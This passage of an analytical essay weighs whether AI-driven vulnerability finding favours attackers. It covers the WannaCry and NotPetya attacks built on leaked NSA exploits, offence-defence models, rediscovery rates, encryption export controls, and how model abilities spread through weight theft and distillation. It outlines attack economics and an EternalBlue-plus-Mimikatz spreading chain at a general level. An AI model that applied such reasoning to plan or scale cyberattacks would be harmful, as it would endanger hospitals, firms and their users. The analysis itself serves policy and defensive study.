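In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, used the same arithmetic to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if some of its members could end it. He extended the formula over many years and found that the median wait for the first use is about 0.7/(n × p) years. If p is one in a million a year, the median wait is 700 years with 1,000 holders, seven years with 100,000 and a little over eight months with a million.

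Sotos counts people as holders of a weapon only if they can make or obtain it and also deliver it on the necessary scale. He therefore puts the number of holders for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though weapon designs are comparatively well known. Publishing a working exploit can make anyone with a computer a holder, while publishing a bomb design adds hardly any.

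The formula also assumes that holders act independently, which real people do not. A million people might hold an attack that nobody has tried. If it works, each has a two-in-a-million chance of using it, and if it doesn't, nobody can. If the two cases are equally likely, the average chance per person is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one use falls from 63% to 43%. If the attack does work, though, there will probably be more uses. Sotos describes his figures as a best case for any given average p, which is right when p varies from person to person but wrong when everyone's chance depends on the same unknown fact.

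People who can use an attack also copy each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that once somebody had committed an act of mass destruction, people everywhere would be thinking about it. Several years without an attack may therefore be little help in predicting the year after the first one.

Differences between people probably matter more than either effect. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos counts one person with k times the usual chance of acting as k ordinary people. One holder with a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting each year then adds as much risk as a thousand holders with a one-in-a-million chance. A publisher cannot vet its readers for such people the way a weapons laboratory can vet its staff, and readers who go looking for a way to do harm are probably more likely than average to act. Going from 1,000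 vetted holders to 100,000 unvetted ones could easily multiply the risk by much more than a hundred.

Nobody has measured p for any of these cases, so the percentages illustrate how risk grows and are not forecasts. The chance of *at least one* use is the right measure only when a single use would be a catastrophe. For lesser attacks, it is more useful to estimate how many there will be and how much damage each will do, which depends on the number of targets.

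### The number of targets

A country that has destroyed one city needs a second nuclear bomb to destroy another, with several more kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum essay on how AI could spread dangerous weapons, refers to the "irreducible physical costs" of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, which remain even if expert advice is free. But once someone has paid to develop an attack program, running it against another computer costs almost nothing.

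Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack to a criminal as

(profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and writing the exploit.

Attackers pay the development cost only once, however many victims there are. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to develop than one for an application with 10 million, but it is not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore concentrate on the most widely used software, even though it is also the best defended. They also tend to use *ransomware*, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them, because it works on nearly anyone who has files. The formula describes criminals who want money better than it describes spies or armies, who may spend heavily on a single target.

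Carlini and colleagues expected large language models to extend attackers' reach in two ways. Cheap automated searches for vulnerabilities could make programs with few users worth attacking, and a model could tailor each attack to its victim. They tested the second idea on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, with more than 95% of its hits correct, while a conventional tool found about 300 and was right slightly under 70% of the time. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, which is still very little for reading the mail of 150 employees. The paper is from May 2025, when models were worse than experts at finding vulnerabilities, so it is better evidence about the economics of attacks than about what models can do now.

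In *Class Breaks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) calls a vulnerability that opens every copy of a system a "class break". He explains that someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door. A flaw in the electronic locks that hotels use may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and he can give his software to people who could never have found the flaw. If the locks are on the internet, he can open them all at once from another country, whereas a burglar using Blaze's master-key trick had to go to each building.

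Schneier compares this change to the difference between burglaries, which affect a few houses in a town each year, and floods, which affect every house or none. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike floods, look for the weakest defences.

Shared software gives the defender the same advantage of scale. If millions of computers share a flaw because they run the same code, the maker can write one patch and send it to all of them for almost nothing. But each owner may have to decide to install the patch, while a single attacker can choose to run a program against a million machines. Two attacks in 2017 showed how much can go wrong between a patch's release and its installation.

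### The leaked NSA tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had tools for breaking into Windows computers. Somebody stole them, probably in 2012 or 2013, judging by the dates on the documents and the versions of Windows the tools could attack. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them on 14 April 2017. *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported alarm among security researchers and Microsoft's statement that it had already patched the vulnerabilities.

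The stolen NSA tools exploited eight Windows vulnerabilities, according to Schneier on Security's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers* (2017). Microsoft had patched four of them by 2014. It patched the other four, including the one used by the EternalBlue tool, only after the NSA disclosed them to the company in early 2017. If the estimated date of the theft is right, the thieves had working zero-days for roughly three to five years before Microsoft patched them.

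Microsoft released the patch on 14 March, a month before the leak, according to its *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). On 12 May, four weeks after the leak, someone released WannaCry, ransomware that used the stolen exploits and spread from machine to machine by itself. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. That evening a security researcher triggered a "kill-switch" in the program that stopped it from locking machines.

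The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services in England, although it did not single out the NHS. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of those trusts and also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. The NHS had not calculated the total cost when the National Audit Office reported on the attack.

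Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the March patch would have protected them. The NHS's technology body had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch, but it could not order them to. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. Before the attack, the technology body had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

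Other machines were harder to fix. About 5% of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing patches. Some of this equipment was inside MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update. Hospitals could have disconnected the scanners from the network, but staff would have had to do more work by hand. Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack. The National Audit Office notes that better-managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched machines from WannaCry.

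NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers had not kept track of the codes needed to unlock the files, so paying was useless. It was meant to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) trace it to Russian military intelligence, which hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. It then spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility, noting that Russian computers were also infected, according to Fortune (2018).

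Some of NotPetya's victims had installed the patch against EternalBlue. The program could use EternalBlue to enter an unpatched computer, find network administrators' passwords in that computer's memory with a second tool, Mimikatz, and use them to log in to patched computers on the same network. One patch can protect everyone from EternalBlue, but a company needs to install it on almost every computer because a single unpatched one can expose the others. Many firms reportedly delayed updates because they feared breaking their own software.

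Crosignani and colleagues list NotPetya losses totaling about $1.8 billion at eight large companies. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. NotPetya also harmed firms it never infected. The economists compared customers of the infected companies with similar firms that had no infected supplier, and conservatively estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

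Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same economists, puts the total damage from NotPetya at an estimated $10 billion. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) gives the same figure for WannaCry and NotPetya together, so the number is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. The list of eight companies leaves out firms in Ukraine and Russia, as well as hospitals and government agencies.

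Within eleven weeks of the leak, attackers had used an exploit from a secret government collection in two worldwide attacks, one of which spread far beyond the country it was aimed at. Somebody had already stolen the tools before the leak, but publication made them available to anyone.

### Easy nukes

In the 2017 attacks, many people could obtain the weapon, and each copy could hit many targets. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been like that. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, Szilard discovers instead that a metal object, a battery and some glass are enough to make a bomb.

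Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government might close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would guess at the reason until some of them got it right. Scientists abroad would make the discovery for themselves. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries and put everybody under surveillance after a few cities were destroyed.

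His argument depends on how many people could build such a bomb. He thinks that in a large enough group, a few will be willing to destroy a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. If 100 million people could build one and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, about a hundred cities would be destroyed each year on average. Together the bombers might bring down civilisation, though none of them could do so alone.

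For Bostrom, the harder a technology is to use, the more destructive each use must be to devastate civilisation. If a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that no such technology exists, though he does not claim that one does.

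The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the common warning that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has never seen a data series showing this. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios lead to bad policy, since one can imagine equally extreme dangers from a government strong enough to prevent them.

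Hanson's objection works well against the claim that the world is already moving towards easy nukes. The 2017 attacks do not refute it, because the NSA built the exploits and a military intelligence service launched the costlier attack. The objection works less well against the thought experiment itself, because easy nukes would come from a sudden discovery. A chart of weapons up to 1932 would not have predicted the nuclear chain reaction, which Szilard thought of in 1933.

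### How destructive are cyberattacks?

Software comes close to the ease of "easy nukes", but it is much more doubtful that it comes anywhere near their destructiveness. In *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence*, Cirenza (2016) collects statements by American, Russian and Chinese officials comparing cyber weapons to nuclear ones, and argues that the comparison is wrong. Stuxnet, then the largest known cyberattack to cause physical damage, broke about a thousand uranium centrifuges, and it was generally accepted in 2016 that no one had died as a direct result of a cyberattack. The effects of cyber weapons are also uncertain, because a patch can make one useless overnight, whereas a country that launches a nuclear weapon knows roughly what it will do.

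Ten years later, Krishnan compared an AI model's hacking ability to the atomic bomb, but conceded that no zero-day exploit had killed people on a nuclear scale. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients from WannaCry, though they could have missed deaths. The attack led to the cancellation of at least 139 urgent referrals for suspected cancer, and a death from a delayed diagnosis is hard to trace to a computer program. Even with a generous allowance for such deaths, WannaCry would still have killed far fewer people than the Hiroshima bomb.

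Most of the damage was also reversible. Maersk reinstalled its systems in ten days. Judge Warren argued for stopping the hydrogen bomb article because nobody could undo a thermonuclear war. That argument is much weaker for an attack whose victims can restore their files and claim their losses. Far more people can use an exploit like EternalBlue than a bomb design, and on far more targets, but the harm to each target is so much smaller that the number of users and targets alone does not put the exploit in the same class.

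Software attacks could do harm closer to that of nuclear weapons if attackers could reliably disable systems that keep people alive. Cirenza thinks the effects might be comparable if an attack on power, transport or nuclear plants also cut off emergency communications, water and supplies of food and medicine. Some of these systems are hard to patch in time. Krishnan notes that operators can't simply push an update to an implanted pacemaker or shut down a reactor for every patch.

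Past losses may be a poor guide to such an attack, because harm can grow faster than the number of targets. In May 2017, the five hospitals that turned emergency patients away could send them to others that were still open. Customers of companies hit by NotPetya got through the disruption by borrowing from banks, and Liberty Street Economics warns that the outcome could have been much worse if the attack had hit the banks too.

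## If attackers and defenders have the same tool, who gains?

When WannaCry spread in May 2017, Microsoft had already released a patch for the vulnerability it used. Attackers and defenders had the same knowledge, but many defenders had not installed the patch. The third test, asymmetry, concerns cases like this.

### Measuring the balance

Students of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence-defence balance*. The political scientist Robert Jervis started the theory in 1978, and early work mostly concerned capturing territory. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend to win for each dollar the defender spends. If a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour with $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

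This way of putting it assumes that $6 million would also be just enough to defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is easy to walk around, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

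Their argument matters for software because giving both sides the same tool is like increasing both their budgets. If an AI model lets attackers and defenders find flaws ten times faster, each side can do what used to take ten times the staff. Who gains then depends on how the balance between attack and defense shifts when both efforts grow together.

### Ten flaws and two searchers

Garfinkel and Dafoe answer this question with a simple model. A program contains N vulnerabilities. An attacker puts in effort A and a defender puts in effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. Neither can find more vulnerabilities than exist, so the attacker finds min(N, A), the smaller of the two numbers, and the defender finds min(N, D).

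The two sides search independently. Whichever flaw the attacker finds, the chance that the defender has missed it is therefore (N − min(N, D)) / N. A flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is a zero-day, so the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance that the defender missed each one | Expected zero-days |
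|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At an effort of 2, each side has found 20% of the flaws. One more unit of effort gives the attacker 0.8 of a zero-day on average, because the defender has missed 80% of the flaws. One more unit by the defender removes only 0.2 of a zero-day, because the attacker knows only 20% of them. At an effort of 8, the attacker gains 0.2 and the defender removes 0.8, because each side has now found most of the flaws. The two amounts are equal at an effort of 5, when each side has found half the flaws.

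The attacker's effort follows the same pattern. He can expect to find one zero-day with 1.25 units of effort if the defender puts in 2, with 2 units if the defender puts in 5, and with 5 units if the defender puts in 8. He needs more effort as the defender puts in more, but his effort is smallest relative to the defender's when the defender has found half the flaws.

In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage, even as both sides add forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider missiles fired at a warship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, two out of ten missiles get through on average. If both sides double their forces, four get through. The ship could prevent this increase only by blocking every possible path, and that many interceptors would probably get in each other's way. Software defenders can catch up in the model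 because a program has a limited number of flaws and defenders remove each one they find.

### Overlap, new code and unfixed flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides find flaws independently. If both tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. Suppose both sides invest equally and the attacker finds five flaws on average. If the defender has found 80% of those flaws instead of 50%, the attacker has one zero-day on average instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do. That would give defenders a reason to welcome a tool that everyone shares.

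In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) asks whether stronger AI systems find everything that weaker ones find, which is an empirical question. If they do, a defender with the best system has little to fear from an attacker with an older one. But if weaker systems sometimes find what stronger ones miss, as happens with human researchers, an attacker can benefit from using a weaker model in an unusual way.

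The formula also keeps the number of flaws fixed, but programmers keep adding code. If each side puts 10 units of effort into a program with ten flaws, the attacker ends up with no zero-days. If new code brings the total to 20 flaws, the same effort gives the attacker 10 × 10 / 20 = 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones.

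The assumption that finding a flaw removes it is probably the least realistic, as WannaCry showed. Suppose, in an example that is not from Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, that attackers and defenders both find all ten flaws but the defenders patch only one. The original formula gives zero, but the attackers can still use nine. These nine are not zero-days, since the maker knows about them, but they still work against unpatched computers.

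To account for this, the calculation can use the number of flaws patched instead of the number the defender has found. With one patch, attackers can use 90% of whatever they find. A tool that speeds up searching but not repair then helps attackers at every level of effort, and the advantage never shifts to defenders. This assumption probably matters more than the others in judging a shared AI tool, because a computer can find flaws, while a repair may have to wait for a busy maker to write it and then for every owner to install it.

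### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The value of a defender's search depends on how often attackers would have found the same flaws. The security specialist Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, suspected that they rarely would. He compared publishing a flaw with keeping quiet about it. Publication brings a wave of attacks at cost C. If the finder says nothing and an attacker discovers the flaw later, users suffer a period of secret attacks, at cost S, and then the same public wave. With p as the chance of that rediscovery, publication reduces the damage only if

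p × (S + C) > C.

If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, p must be above two thirds.

Rescorla had no direct measure of p, so he looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws. When a program has few flaws, each discovery leaves noticeably fewer to find, so the rate of discovery should fall. The rate stays level if the number of flaws is vast, and two people will then hardly ever find the same one. He took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database as of May 2003. He examined four programs separately, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no reliable fall in the rate for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a program, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

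He also fitted a curve to all the data together, which he expected to exaggerate how fast flaws run out. The chance that somebody finds a given flaw within t months is then

1 − e^(−t/48.6),

or about 22% in a year. Even on this curve, he argued, publication was hard to justify, because people would rather suffer a wave of attacks later than now.

Rescorla's argument has two problems. First, he had no separate measure of how many people were searching for flaws. If that number doubled while the rate of discovery stayed level, flaws were getting harder to find. Second, he thought attackers' discoveries would not stay secret for long, citing an estimate that they become public after about a month. The theft of the NSA's tools suggests that they can stay secret for years.

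Practitioners also disagreed about overlap, meaning how often different people find the same bugs. On a cryptography mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question needed more study. A later message by Simon (2004), in a thread that shares the paper's title, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, quotes Rescorla asking why obvious errors survive so long in popular code if auditors find the same bugs. Perhaps nobody had looked, in which case overlap would rise quickly once a cheap tool could search everywhere.

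In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment found signs that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD were running out. Later work with more data confirmed this, but showed that the decline started later and was slower than he had predicted.

Better evidence came from exploit developers who keep vulnerabilities secret. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits from a group of developers they call BUSBY. More than half of the exploits used vulnerabilities that were still publicly unknown. Ablon and Bogart measured how long vulnerabilities lasted before somebody else found and disclosed them. The average was 6.9 years among the 127 exploits with suitable records. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more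 than nine and a half years.

The rate of rediscovery depends heavily on the period measured. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed about 40% of the vulnerabilities. But a group with a secret stock would regularly discard the disclosed ones, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share disclosed between one clear-out and the next. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days. They suggest that private developers and public bug hunters may look for different flaws and use different methods. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than reading code does.

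The yearly figure of 5.76% is hard to reconcile with the average lifetime of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart got the lifetime from a curve that assumes a constant risk of death, which implies that about 13.5% of flaws die each year. The two results come from different subsets of the data. The 5.76% is also a median of yearly rates that varied a lot, and the group behind it included flaws that had vanished when programmers happened to rewrite the code. A yearly rate anywhere between 6% and 14% seems consistent with the data.

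Others doubted that BUSBY was typical. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an exploit seller at Exodus, said the average life he had seen was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the data measure how often vulnerabilities become public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign spies finding the same ones and keeping them secret, which no public database can record.

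*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. In those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. This suggests that some flaws become easy to find at a particular moment, perhaps because several people have just gained access to a new method or tool.

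In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, all these rates are on the side of the curve where extra effort helps attackers. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 6 in a year, the attacker has 6 × 94 / 100, or about 5.6 zero-days. A tool that doubles both sides' output raises that to 12 × 88 / 100, or about 10.6. Attackers end up with fewer than they had before the tool only when each side finds more than 94 of the 100 flaws, so a moderately good tool would make things worse for defenders, though one that finds nearly everything could help them. The rates were measured before AI models became good at finding flaws, so they describe the starting point.

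### One flaw or all of them

Many people think attackers have a permanent advantage because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all. Looking only at the expected number of zero-days makes this argument seem weaker than it is. Suppose each side finds a random eight of the ten flaws. The attacker has no zero-day only if the defender has found the same eight. There are 45 possible sets of eight, so the attacker has at least one zero-day about 98% of the time. If each side finds nine, the chance is still 90%, though the expected number of zero-days is only 0.9. Better searching by both sides barely hinders an attacker who needs only one flaw until defenders have found almost all of them.

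But one flaw is often not enough for a successful attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that attackers must get past every defence. An intruder may have to enter a network, gain administrator privileges and reach the valuable machines without setting off an alarm. If an attack takes five such steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and any failure ends it, the intruder succeeds about 3% of the time. An intruder who can fail unnoticed and try again does much better.

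Defenders can therefore gain a lot without finding every flaw. Ablon and Bogart advise them to assume that somebody will break in and to design systems that limit the damage. Better-managed firewalls, for example, could have stopped WannaCry. Defenders also choose how to build their networks and can watch them all the time, although attackers choose the target and when to attack.

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, argued in 2017 that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on the skill and organisation of the people on each side. The unenforceable warnings that NHS trusts received before WannaCry fit her view well. Withers describes an older failure that also fits. In 2007 the non-profit MITRE Corporation listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of vulnerability, which were well known to defenders and easy to detect. Most of them are still among the most common and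 most serious flaws.

Two groups that download the same model may have very different abilities, depending on how skilfully they use it. Google researchers improved language models' results on a test of finding vulnerabilities 20-fold by giving them ordinary programming tools and letting them explore and correct themselves. Skill could favour either side, since a large software company has more experts than most criminals but a small hospital has fewer. In a 2024 trial, the US government's cybersecurity agency found that analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn AI tools that improved their work very little.

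Others think the balance has rarely shifted, because each side adapts to the other. The history of malicious software partly supports them. Computer worms began copying themselves automatically in the 1980s, and defenders responded with programs that recognised known threats. Attackers then wrote software that changes its own code, which by 2018 made up as much as 94% of the malicious programs defenders discovered. Defenders turned to machine learning to detect suspicious behaviour. This history is a good reason to distrust predictions that consider only one side's new tool. But adapting takes time, so a sudden change can still do a lot of damage in the meantime.

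### What AI changes

Lohn finds no general answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. He expects it to strengthen some of the 18 arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. He does not try to add them up, which seems sensible because a spy who wants to stay hidden for years and a criminal who wants a quick ransom depend on different advantages.

Withers judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. AI can monitor a whole network at once and react as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can pool their data on threats, while attackers often have to work in secret. But he thought three developments could reverse that advantage.

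One reason attackers might gain is the cost of running the best models. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run, so a defender could use them everywhere. If a thorough search of one program by an AI model cost $10,000, an organisation with 1,000 programs would have to pay $10 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick ten and pay $100,000. Withers notes that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but the most capable models remain expensive, and they do better the longer they run.

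The argument is weaker for widely used software, because the maker can pay for one search on behalf of millions of customers. It is stronger for programs a company wrote for itself, and for free software that a few volunteers maintain.

AI could also automate whole attacks. A program can spread in seconds, but a sophisticated operation may take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If AI did the preparation, a government could choose targets and time its strikes to match its army's operations. The attack might also need no instructions from outside, so defenders would not see the network traffic that often reveals intruders. Withers called a fully autonomous hacker speculative, but AI agents have advanced a great deal since then, and his argument about speed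 has become more pressing.

His last concern is that attackers can put up with unreliable tools. A criminal may be satisfied with an AI agent that fails at nine break-ins and succeeds at the tenth, but a hospital can't use a defensive system that wrongly shuts down one ward in ten. Attackers may even trick an automatic defence into locking out the people it should protect.

The same difference affects patching. Attackers have usually needed days or weeks to turn a new patch into an exploit. AI can shorten that time, which puts pressure on defenders to install every patch immediately, without testing it. Installing untested updates can cause widespread disruption, as happened in July 2024 with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Defenders gain from a shared tool only if it also helps them write patches that are safe to install quickly.

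## Can software be kept from people who would misuse it?

Even a tool that does badly on all three tests may not be worth restricting. If attackers will get it anyway, a restriction mainly keeps it from defenders, who are more likely to obey the law. Secrecy therefore makes sense only if the tool also meets the practical condition of containability.

### What a delay is worth

Secrets about software seldom last for decades, so a restriction mostly delays access. Judge Warren valued delay in itself, because a country can't use a hydrogen bomb until it has one. Delaying dangerous software has some of the same value, but most of the benefit comes from the defensive work that people finish before attackers catch up.

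Suppose a developer has an AI model that finds serious flaws in common programs, and lends it only to the makers of those programs. If they fix a share f of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open after t months is

(1 − f)^t.

If software makers fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, 41% are still open after four months and 21% after seven. If they fix 5% a month, 81% and 70% are still open. These rates are invented, but they show that the same head start over attackers can help a great deal or very little, depending on how fast the makers work. A developer who shares the model with no one only delays attacks, because the flaws will still be there when attackers get a similar model.

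Defenders have a head start while they can use the best closed models and attackers have no equivalent model without safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, calls this period "preparation time".

Defenders may not know when that time has run out. While the NSA stayed silent about the Windows flaws that its stolen tools exploited, the thieves had access to them but Microsoft, the only company that could patch them, did not.

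### Encryption as a munition

The United States has already tried to contain encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, encryption needed special machines or expensive mainframe computers, and the NSA dominated American research on it.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical system built on a related idea. Mathematicians working for British intelligence had made both discoveries a few years earlier, but keeping them secret did not stop academics from finding the same methods independently.

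In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography research at an international conference might break the arms export rules. The MIT group stopped mailing out its paper for some months. Hellman presented two students' results himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the students should not take the risk. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted authority over cryptography similar to the authority the Department of Energy had over nuclear research. Congress never gave it to him, and the agency settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily.

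The US government listed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In the 1990s companies could easily get permission only for weak versions. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and the usual limit for exported programs was 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion keys. Americans could use 128 bits, which gives about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser, using his institute's computers.

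Individuals were much harder to control than companies. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. It reached the internet and soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Because the rules did not restrict printed books, his supporters later exported PGP's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

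In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The Department replied that all of it was a munition, though it later exempted the paper. In Bernstein's lawsuit against the government, *Bernstein v. United States*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She then struck down the licensing scheme because it restrained publication without proper safeguards, such as a deadline for decisions or review by a court.

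A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with Patel in May 1999, by two votes to one, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Like the *Progressive* case, *Bernstein* ended without a binding appeals ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but the government can still regulate protected speech in some ways. This reasoning may not help someone who publishes model weights much, since people do not read weights to learn each other's ideas.

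The US government relaxed the controls for commercial reasons as much as legal ones. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals that had no such limits. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the rules, let companies export strong encryption in retail products after a technical review. It also let people post source code online if they notified the government.

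The export controls did have some effect, because large companies shipped weak encryption to foreign customers for years. But encryption is mainly defensive, so those customers were less safe from criminals as well as from the NSA. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys once required for export, because programmers had never removed support for them.

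The history of these controls shows that the government could restrict companies with products to sell, but could do little about a free program that anyone could copy. It does not show that governments should let every dangerous program circulate, because leaks of encryption gave more people protection, while leaks of a powerful attack tool would put them in danger.

### How a model's abilities spread

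An AI model is also easy to copy once someone has the weights, but much harder to create than PGP. People who want an advanced model's abilities can train their own model, steal the weights, or train a weaker model on the advanced model's answers. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses all three routes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

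Training a similar model independently takes skilled people, data and a lot of computing power, but no access to the original. In 2019, while OpenAI was holding back the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University trained and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed one of them and report that the pair wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same. The student thought a delay of several months was too long, since people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before making them public.

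Training a leading model is harder now, but knowledge of how to do it still spreads. Toner notes that a valuable training method may fit in a single sentence. Researchers remember such methods when they change employers, and in 2023 an intruder got some from OpenAI's internal messages.

Stealing a leading model's weights would save the thief months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. The weights probably fill several terabytes, so smuggling them out would be awkward but not impossible. Toner's examples of thefts involve other material. A former Google employee, Linwei Ding, was found guilty in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. These cases don't show that the weights are safe, because a thief who had them would have good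 reason to keep quiet.

The third route is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do this openly with their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash series. A rival can do it by opening accounts and asking the stronger model a very large number of questions. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

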